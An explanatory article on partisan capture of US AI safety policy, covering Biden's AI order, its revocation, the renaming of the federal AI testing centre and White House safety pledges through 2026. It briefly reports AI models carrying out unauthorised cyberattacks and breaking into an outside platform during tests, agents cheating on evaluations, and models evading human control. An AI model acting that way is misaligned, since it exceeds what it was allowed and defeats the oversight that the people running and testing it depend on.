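# Partisan capture of AI safety policy

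## What does it mean for a faction to capture AI safety policy?

AI safety policy is the set of promises, tests, rules and institutions meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Partisan capture occurs when officials adopt, enforce or drop a safety measure mainly to benefit a party or faction, whatever the effect on safety. A faction here is an organised group that seeks control of policy to advance its own programme. It may sit inside one party or draw members from several.

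US President Joe Biden signed an order on AI oversight in 2023, and President Donald Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI wanted more government oversight. Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", while Democrats pressed for a stronger response. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described Trump as wholly committed to AI and unmoved by warnings about it. Democrats will retake Congress in 2027, so control over AI policy will soon be divided. We can't tell from party labels alone whether any of these people are acting for their faction or for the public as they see it. Accusations of capture are easy to make, and the term is useful only if it is possible to find that it doesn't apply.

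### The models and the harms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier by what systems can do and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology advances. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (December 2026) described frontier models that solve complex, multistep problems on their own and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

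The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, sorts AI risks into three groups. Malicious use covers scams, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated answers to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from wide adoption, such as job losses and people's growing dependence on AI when making decisions.

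### Who can make a rule

American safety measures come in four main forms. One is the voluntary promise, a company's public commitment to do something such as test a model for dangerous abilities before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that risk management was still largely voluntary.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but the power has long been accepted as part of the office (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). An order has the force of law only where it rests on authority that the Constitution or Congress has given the president (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders*, 2014).

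Congress delegates to agencies the power to write binding rules on some subject. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that an agency must normally publish a notice of its proposal and take public comments before it issues a final rule. A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. Promises and orders are easier to undo than agency rules, and statutes are the hardest to undo.

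The president directs federal agencies, including CAISI, the AI testing centre in the Commerce Department. Congress writes statutes and appropriates money. States can pass their own AI laws unless federal law displaces them (preemption). Congress has been slow to legislate, so states have acted instead. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) counts more than 150 pieces of state legislation on AI and algorithmic tools between 2019 and 2022.

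The White House now wants Congress to preempt state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, a position that Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 supports. *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground*, in Biometric Update, describes a choice between a federal floor, which state rules could exceed, and a ceiling, which they could not. A legislator might vote for a ceiling because fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow or because the other party runs the strictest states, and we can't tell which from the vote alone.

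### What capture is and is not

Most writing on capture concerns industry capture, in which companies control the regulation that applies to them. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say capture occurs when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The economist George Stigler thought regulation normally works this way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) extends the concern to AI, where innovation is fast, companies know far more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated.

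Partisan capture differs from industry capture in who benefits. Carpenter and Moss allow that interests other than industry can capture a regulation, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would attract many such interests. Bagg's *Fighting Power with Power* (2021) has the broadest definition, in which capture occurs whenever public power serves a "partial faction" or private actor at the public's expense. Industry capture is one variety of this.

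Industry capture and partisan capture can occur separately. If both parties vote for a testing law that the largest AI developers drafted, with paperwork that only those developers can afford, that is industry capture without partisan capture. If a White House orders extra inspections of one company because its executives gave money to the opposing party, and every company in the field objects, that is partisan capture, and industry is among those harmed. The two can also occur together, as when a president drops a test to thank corporate donors.

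Unlike Bagg, Carpenter and Moss require that someone intend the result, because a group can benefit from a policy by luck or as a by-product of a rule that serves everyone. Partisan capture needs this stricter standard because its definition depends on why officials act. A fair test is whether the same officials would have made the same choice if it had not benefited their faction.

A captured measure can still protect people. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture. Under weak capture, a regulation loses only part of its value. For example, an audit that a president ordered for a campaign advertisement may still find a dangerous flaw.

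Capture is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement about risk, because AI leaves so much room for disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Two honest officials can therefore read the same evidence and disagree about whether to act now or wait.

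The parties can also disagree about what to regulate. Reason, a libertarian magazine, observed in *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) that Republican bills in Congress tend to target the development of models, while Democratic bills tend to target the people who misuse them. A bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, co-sponsored by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers to submit frontier models to the Energy Department before deployment. Eight Democrats and four Republicans co-sponsor another Hawley bill, which would keep AI companions away from minors. Reason opposes both bills because it believes heavy regulation would forfeit enormous gains to humanity. Someone who holds that view whichever party is in office is taking a position on risk, which is not partisan capture.

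### Four tests

Motives are hard to see. Four patterns of conduct are easier, and each can serve as a test.

- The sponsor test: support for a measure changes with its sponsor while its content stays the same.
- The loyalty test: companies or officials receive rewards for their loyalty.
- The credit test: names and credit change while the tasks do not.
- The turnover test: measures lapse when power changes hands, without new evidence about the risk.

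*Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) provides an experimental model for the sponsor test. Cohen gave 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, nearly all from an introductory psychology course, an invented news report about a welfare plan. One version of the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, with many extras. The other paid $250 a month and stopped for good after eighteen months. Half the students read that 95 per cent of House Democrats supported the plan, and the other half read that 95 per cent of House Republicans supported it.

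On a seven-point scale, liberals gave the plan an average of 5.46 when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 without. Whether the plan was lavish or harsh had no direct effect on either group's ratings. Yet the students rated the plan's details as a major influence on their views and the party's position as a minor one.

Cohen's participants were a few dozen committed partisans, so the effect of party positions on people's views may differ in size among the general public, though its direction is probably the same. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments on a hypothetical trade agreement and found significantly lower support among people who learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party favoured it. Cohen also expected the effect to be strongest where a policy's merits are ambiguous, as they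 are for most proposals for auditing AI.

Voters who follow such a party cue, a signal of where their party stands, do not capture policy themselves, but they make capture worthwhile, since a leader can win or lose support for a measure without changing its content. Poll trends are weaker evidence of this than experiments. *Support for AI Development* (2024) shows Republican support for developing AI rising above Democratic support from December 2024, just after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The paper offers the link between holding power and supporting AI as a hypothesis, and AI in general is not a measure with fixed content.

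For the loyalty test, the most useful comparison is between two companies with the same safety record but different politics. If only one receives contracts, quick approvals or exemptions, loyalty is a plausible reason. Appointments are harder to judge because every government hires people who share its programme, but the sign to look for is a qualified official losing a post for reporting an unwelcome test result.

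The credit test is the weakest of the four because credit claiming, a politician's effort to be seen as the cause of something voters value, is routine in politics. The AI Safety Institute, for example, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that Jacobson and colleagues count among the signs of a shifting policy landscape. To tell whether policy changed or only who gets credit for it, someone has to check whether the staff still test the same models for the same dangers. If they don't, the reasons for the policy change need examining.

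The turnover test is easiest to apply to executive orders. In *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, the Congressional Research Service follows one policy through three presidents: Bill Clinton issued an order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked it in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in January 2009. Each acted within weeks of taking office, so the change of president explains the timing better than any new discovery would. Even so, a new president may weigh old evidence differently and say so openly, which is disagreement rather than capture. The sign of capture is a reversal for which nobody gives a reason related to the risk.

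People apply such tests unevenly. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* (2022), a study of 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents, found that interest groups disagreed about whether the same process was captured even when they shared a definition. Groups that had not gotten their way were more likely to say it was. Showing that a party gained is also not enough to establish capture. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll's point that every regulation moves money around, so anyone looking for winners will find some. Similarly, every popular safety measure will help whoever passed it.

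### One audit rule, two presidents

Suppose a Democratic president proposes a rule that an outside auditor must test each frontier model before its release, checking whether it can help someone make a biological weapon and whether it evades its operators' control. The company must send the results to CAISI thirty days before release. Now suppose a Republican president had proposed the rule instead, word for word and with the same penalties.

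A June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute gives a rough baseline for how the public would react. It found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release, according to the Star-Telegram article *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* The question as quoted does not name a president, although Trump had signed an order on AI a few weeks earlier. The twelve-point gap looks like ordinary disagreement. If Republican support fell to 40 per cent under a Democratic president and rose to 80 per cent under a Republican one, the swing would be a response to the president's party.

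A senator might vote against the rule both times because she thinks a thirty-day delay would hurt the country more than the audit would help it. She may be mistaken, but her position is honest. Her colleague calls the rule prudent when his own party's president proposes it and a power grab when the other party's president does. He fails the sponsor test unless he can name a difference between the two cases other than who proposed the rule.

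A legislator who supports a rule under one president and opposes the same text under another can often give a reason other than party. He might say that the other president has filled CAISI with campaign staff, and that how well a rule works depends on who enforces it. That is a fair objection, since the same text can be enforced differently. One way to test it is to offer an amendment that has a lottery pick the auditor and takes CAISI's political appointees out of the process. If he still votes no, distrust of the enforcers was probably not his reason.

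It is also reasonable for people to warm somewhat to a policy because its sponsor is unexpected. Cohen's students rated the generous plan above the harsh one when Republicans backed it (4.94 against 3.70), perhaps because people trust a politician who takes a position they wouldn't expect. A listener may fairly conclude that a president known for disliking regulation had a strong reason to propose this one.

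Suppose the rule passes, and the president exempts a company whose chief executive spoke at the party convention but refuses to exempt a rival with the same audit results. That decision fails the loyalty test. The next president gives the audits a patriotic name, keeps the auditors and their questions, and claims that the country was previously unprotected. This fails the credit test but does little direct damage, because the audits continue. A third president repeals the rule on the first day in office and gives no reason except who wrote it. That repeal fails the turnover test. If the same president had instead repealed the rule after two years of audits that found nothing the companies had missed, the repeal would count as a judgement about risk, good or bad.

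### Harm that a later government cannot undo

Factions bend tax law and farm subsidies too, but a later government can usually fix those. It may not be able to undo some AI harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, after its release. If a testing rule lapses for two years and a company publishes a model that helps people make pathogens, the next government can restore the rule but cannot collect the copies. Loss of control over AI is the extreme case. The World Internet Conference recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keeping the means of shutdown ready where consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse.

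This argument covers only part of safety policy. If the rules against AI-written scams lapse, people will be harmed, but a later government can restore the rules and the scams will mostly subside. Caution also does harm when it delays a treatment for years and people die waiting for it.

There is also a serious case that elected governments should set AI safety policy and answer for it at the polls. Carpenter and Moss note that some theorists treat the repeated choices of democratic majorities as the most legitimate measure of the public interest. On that view, a party that wins after promising to cut AI testing, and then cuts it, has carried out the public's decision. Bagg grants that a powerful bureaucracy beyond popular oversight is dangerous, which is also the main democratic objection to handing AI policy to an independent agency. Elections also provide a restraint that experts cannot.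 As long as no faction is sure of keeping power, each has reason to avoid brazenly partisan use of the state, because its opponents may hold the same powers next.

Elections don't fully restrain factions. James Madison, whose definition of faction Carpenter and Moss quote, thought a majority could also be a faction if a common passion or interest set it against the rights of others. Elections also come after the fact, which is late for harms that can't be reversed. Still, the democratic argument limits what should count as capture. If a government campaigned for less testing and repealed the rules with its reasons on the record, voters can judge that decision, even if it proves a bad one. They don't have that chance when a government keeps the tests in public but quietly exempts its friends.

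## How did AI safety become a party matter in the United States?

Neither American party was closely associated with AI safety before the autumn of 2023. Trump signed an order on trustworthy AI in government in December 2020. Biden issued a much longer order three years later, which required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and gave those officers duties that Trump's order had set out. By July 2024 the Republican Party was promising to repeal Biden's order, saying it imposed left-wing ideas.

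### Biden's order and the institute

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. The strictest part dealt with "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring companies developing these models to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights (trained parameters) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied to any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

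These were duties to report. Nothing in the order let Commerce stop a company from releasing a model that had tested badly.

That same week, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in remarks published by the Commerce Department. The order never mentions the institute, although MeriTalk, which covers government technology, credits the order with creating it. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Biden directed NIST to set up the institute to support Commerce's new duties. Revoking the order would therefore not close the institute, which mattered in 2025.

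At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans on his first day back in office (The Washington Times, 2024). The deadline for the company reports was still weeks away, so he can't have been judging how well they worked, though he may have objected in principle.

The Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform the following July. The platform covers AI in two sentences, in a chapter on the economy, just below cryptocurrency. In the first, the party promises to repeal a "dangerous" order that "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In the second, it supports AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Neither sentence mentions weapons, cyberattacks or testing. Fortune (2024) observed that month that AI was not yet a top concern for voters. The parties' leaders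 had taken sides before most of the public had a view, so many people could still take their view from their party.

### Was safety policy partisan already?

When accused of politicising safety, Republicans replied that Democrats had done it first. They pointed to the order's provisions on equity, the danger of censorship and the donors behind some of the government's advisers.

The complaint about equity has the most support in the order's text. Biden wrote that AI policy must be consistent with his administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights", and he cited his earlier order on racial equity. One section covers discrimination in policing, public benefits, hiring and housing. Elsewhere the order calls for collective bargaining, "an equitable clean energy economy" and diversity practices in federal hiring, and it gives the head of the White House Gender Policy Council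 a seat on a new AI council. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements in health programmes to AI systems.

Biden's order was recognisably a Democratic programme, and a Republican who wanted its reports on biological weapons had to accept the rest as well. But much of its civil rights section directed agencies to enforce existing laws against discrimination, and Trump could have removed that section without changing the reporting duty. The equity provisions are a good reason to amend the order, but they don't explain why he ended the reporting duty too, or show that Biden's officials wanted the reports for partisan reasons.

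The censorship claim has less support. Biden's order listed disinformation among AI's possible harms and called for work on labelling AI-generated content, which would worry anyone who thinks officials use the word "disinformation" for opinions they dislike. The passage closest to a speech rule covers recommendations to federal agencies on safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from the AI they use themselves. The order did not tell companies to suppress anyone's speech, and it warned that misuse of personal data could chill First Amendment rights. A weaker version of the fear is reasonable, because federal agencies are large customers and a company that adjusts a model to suit them may sell the same model to everyone else.

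The claim about donors concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and ranks AI catastrophe among the gravest risks. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, a major donor to Democrats. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy money supported AI fellows working in Congress and federal agencies. It also reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft Biden's order. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute chose Paul Christiano, a researcher with long-standing ties to the movement, as its head of AI safety.

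These links were real, and voters were entitled to know about them. But this complaint is hard to reconcile with the one about equity. Effective altruists cared most about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The order covers those subjects in its security section, and Trump's officials later kept most of them among the testing centre's tasks. The provisions that Republicans called left-wing came from civil rights groups and unions, which had little to do with effective altruism. If effective altruists had too much influence, they had it as a donor network promoting a cause. Partisan capture would require officials to have adopted the tests to benefit that network or the Democratic Party, and nobody has shown that they did.

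Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made an objection that does not depend on these claims. He said in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree". This is a serious objection about who should make the rules, because Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute about industry and national defence, for a purpose that Congress had never debated. The same objection applies when a Republican president makes AI policy by order.

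### The reversal of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. He did so in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note to the US Code on CounselStack, a legal database. The AI order was fifty-ninth on the list of Biden's actions that Trump cancelled that day, and he gave no separate reason for cancelling it.

The White House gave its reasons for the reversal three days later, with Executive Order 14179. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and said they would stifle private innovation and threaten American leadership. The White House based its case on these harms and did not argue that the danger had shrunk or that the reports had been useless. The reversal looks partisan on the turnover test because of its timing and the lack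 of a risk assessment. However, Trump had announced it more than a year earlier and campaigned on it, so voters had the chance to judge it.

In the new order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told his advisers to write an action plan and review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Eric Gastfriend, director of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune (2025) that agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies after Trump repealed Biden's order that Monday. He called the new order a "placeholder" for a strategy that did not exist yet.

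Vice President JD Vance set the tone in February at an international AI summit in Paris, where he said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also said that some safety concerns remained valid, and that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Axios noted in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that the administration had left its own AI Safety Institute out of the trip.

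On 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* and Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in government. The plan's three pillars, according to the Commerce Department's *Artificial Intelligence* page, are accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. In the plan, the White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risk, which acted on the Republican platform's complaint about left-wing ideas.

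The plan's security proposals were much closer to Biden's. It called for government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and for research into how AI systems work and how to control them. It also proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, to stop people from ordering the parts of a pathogen. Biden had told agencies to attach a similar condition to their life-sciences funding. The plan did not bring back mandatory reporting by AI developers.

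### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, applied Vance's suspicion of incumbents to Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had published an essay about his fears of where AI was heading. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. He also accused the company of using Democratic states to bring in "woke AI" rules, and linked it to Biden's agenda because it had hired several of Biden's AI officials.

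Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. He pointed out that the company had praised the Action Plan, had a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million, and preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, but that law exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million from its main duties. He also said Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because they were among its customers.

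Sacks had made two accusations, one of industry capture and one of serving a party. The revenue threshold is a good reply to the first for start-ups but a weaker one for large rivals, because a company that already publishes a safety framework will spend less to comply with such a law than a competitor that doesn't. That advantage alone does not establish capture. Carpenter and Moss would ask for evidence that Anthropic sought the law to gain the advantage and did so at the public's expense, and Sacks offered none.

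The accusation that Anthropic serves a party is easier to check. Anthropic agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test its models in 2024, under Biden, and kept working with it under Trump. It asked both administrations for testing and disclosure. Anthropic also hired Biden officials, which gave the White House some reason to wonder about its sympathies but doesn't show that its position on safety depended on who was president.

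### One testing centre, three names

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The table compares the institute's tasks under each name. The first column combines its founding announcement with its work in 2024, because its original duties were spread over several documents. The second follows the list that MeriTalk quoted in 2025, and the third follows the list that NIST now posts on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page.

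| Task | AI Safety Institute (2023) | CAISI (June 2025) | CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and standards | For the safety, security and testing of models | For security, plus help with voluntary industry standards | Same |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Emerging risks, including those to national security | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical | Same |
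| Known impacts of AI | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Authenticating AI-made content | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Assessing rival countries' AI and its spread | Not listed | Added | Same |
| Looking for backdoors and foreign influence | Not listed | Added | Same |
| Working with other agencies | Yes, through a taskforce | Yes | Same |
| Work abroad | Partnership with allied institutes | Opposing "burdensome" foreign rules; US dominance of standards | Same |

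Nearly all the change came with the first renaming. Lutnick's department dropped work on authenticating AI-made content and the general brief on AI's impacts, and added scrutiny of foreign systems. It changed the purpose of the work abroad from building common safety practice with allies to protecting American companies from other countries' regulators. It kept the voluntary agreements and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as "more or less the same".

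Biden's order named the evasion of human control as a danger and the 2025 list does not, but it is hard to tell from the lists whether the concern was dropped. The phrase "demonstrable risks" could be read as a way of leaving it out. However, the three named risks are only examples, and the centre's research blog has since covered AI agents that cheat on their evaluations, a closely related subject.

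The second renaming changed almost nothing except that "SI" replaced "AI" throughout and "NIST staff" replaced a reference to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that, for now, "Super Intelligence" has the statutory definition of artificial intelligence. Biden's order used the same definition.

### Names, tasks and practice

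The first renaming nearly kept the word "safety". Five days before Lutnick's announcement, Axios reported that the new name would be the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and that a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities. At an awards ceremony on 27 May, Lutnick said that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and promised voluntary testing without regulation, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A week later he described much the same job for the center, but condemned "censorship and regulations" that officials had imposed "under the guise of national security".

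Testing continued under the new name. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That figure is cumulative, so it doesn't show how many evaluations took place after the change of president. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards so that evaluators can see what a model can do, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. The agreements with three more companies suggest that the government had not given up on safety testing.

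Policy changed as well as labels. The companies' legal duty to report, the largest single loss of the period, ended on Trump's first day, while the AI Safety Institute kept its name for another four months. By 30 September 2026, the day after Trump's order, NIST had retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence*, but the centre's work stayed the same.

The centre now makes less of its work public, although its name and tasks have not changed. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from the Associated Press, reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It has still released a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves what people can do, and NIST is taking comments on it until February 2027, but outsiders can't use the guide to find out how a particular model performed. Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on the safety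 of AI systems had stopped appearing. Nothing on the centre's official list of tasks requires it to publish its findings.

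## What does a government gain from announcing companies' safety promises?

A government that announces companies' safety promises appears to be in control of AI without having to pass a law. Biden announced such promises in July 2023, three months before he signed his executive order on AI. Trump did the same in September 2026, after a summer in which AI models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. The companies gain goodwill and perhaps a delay in binding rules. Nobody has published such a bargain, so we have to infer it from what each side did.

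### How the exchange works

Governments usually announce companies' safety promises after public alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during internal testing. More disclosures followed from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Such disclosures put pressure on a president to respond. Statutes and agency rules take time, but a president can get executives to sign promises within a day. On 29 September, Trump invited them to lunch and had their signatures by evening.

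Announcing companies' safety promises lets a politician tell voters that he has acted, and a signed document makes it easier for him to explain why he has no bill. Trump promised in the morning never to "stifle" AI and said after the lunch that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, left the same lunch without committing to any legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

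Part of what the companies gain is reputation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the promises "should give people more confidence" in the technology. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, included his post in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) and described the White House as trying to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation".

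It is harder to show that the promises delayed binding rules. Trump had opposed new AI rules for months, so binding rules were unlikely that autumn whatever the companies signed. At most, the promises made Republicans in Congress more comfortable with waiting.

Neither side can easily hold the other to the bargain. A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. The president can't guarantee that Congress won't regulate the companies, and the next president isn't bound by the deal. Because both sides risk so little, they can agree quickly.

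### Three White House pledges

Seven companies signed Biden's voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) details the eight promises they made, including to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do and where they failed. Biden's White House presented the commitments as a "bridge to regulation" but had no way to enforce them, according to Augusta Free Press' *Seven AI companies commit to outside testing and investment in cybersecurity*.

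The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, complained about this limit in a letter to the administration, but he also thought the promises could "shape developer norms" (Augusta Free Press' *Warner encourages Biden on AI commitments*).

In March 2026 Trump used the same approach for electricity. Seven companies signed his Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the new power generation and grid upgrades that their data centres need, so that household bills would not rise. This is the clearest example of credit claiming among the three pledges, although it was not a safety measure. The White House collected tributes in *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told him that the companies were "making themselves accountable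 to you, Mr. President, and to the American people". Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, told Trump "we want to be on your team". David Sacks contrasted the pledge with Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban new data centres.

The pledge came in an election year when energy costs were a leading concern for voters, as The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge* pointed out. Critics doubted that anyone could build power plants fast enough to relieve the grid. A household can at least see whether its bill has gone up, but not how much of the rise is due to a data centre.

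The table compares these two pledges with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, named after the term Trump ordered agencies to adopt the same day. Most of the Accord's wording appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

| | Voluntary commitments (July 2023) | Ratepayer Protection Pledge (March 2026) | Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) |
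|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; nine more by July 2024 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Duties | Eight, including model testing, sharing information and protecting weights | Pay for new power generation and grid upgrades | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Auditor | None for compliance; outside experts do some of the model testing | None announced | Each company finds its own |
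| Publication | Reports on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | None announced | No duty to publish; audit reports go to a board committee |
| Penalty | None | None | None |
| Who claimed credit | Biden's White House | Trump and his officials, with thanks from the companies | Trump, with praise from Sacks |

The Accord's signatories promised an outside check on whether their safeguards work, which Biden's 2023 commitments did not include. Unlike those commitments, the Accord does not include a promise to publish anything. But the 2023 commitments have not lapsed. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues, and Trump left them in place when he revoked Biden's order. Five of the six companies in the Accord, all except xAI, had therefore already promised to report publicly on their models.

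Microsoft and Amazon are missing from the Accord, though both had signed the other two pledges. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### What the Accord requires

Under the Accord's four layers, each company agreed to:

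1. monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, watching for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep the models from hacking into systems;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work, and of seeing that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

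The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so weak controls can pass. Suppose a company's only protection against biological misuse is a filter that blocks a few dozen words. If the filter blocks those words, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works. The Accord sets no minimum standard for the controls and no level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or withdraw it.

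The accord also has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write their own standards, which may fill some of these gaps. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, gave the Accord more credit. He reported that the companies had committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle in their development work. That would be a real advance on 2023, but the wording about auditors is weaker than that, since a company could satisfy it with an occasional visit.

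### "Morally binding"

When reporters asked whether the Accord was binding, Trump replied that it was "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he also compared it to a constitution. Asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people". His better argument was that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide some regulation. Criminal law applies to AI companies, but prosecutors can act only after someone has broken it.

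The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters the Accord was only "a start". Sacks, who had left his White House post earlier in the year, sounded more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership.

A week earlier, according to Sanger, Trump had been calling the reports of misbehaving AI agents a "HOAX". If he believed that, he had little safety reason to seek promises against hacking by AI models. He may have sincerely wanted to calm a public he thought was needlessly afraid, or he may have wanted something to show voters five weeks before the midterm elections.

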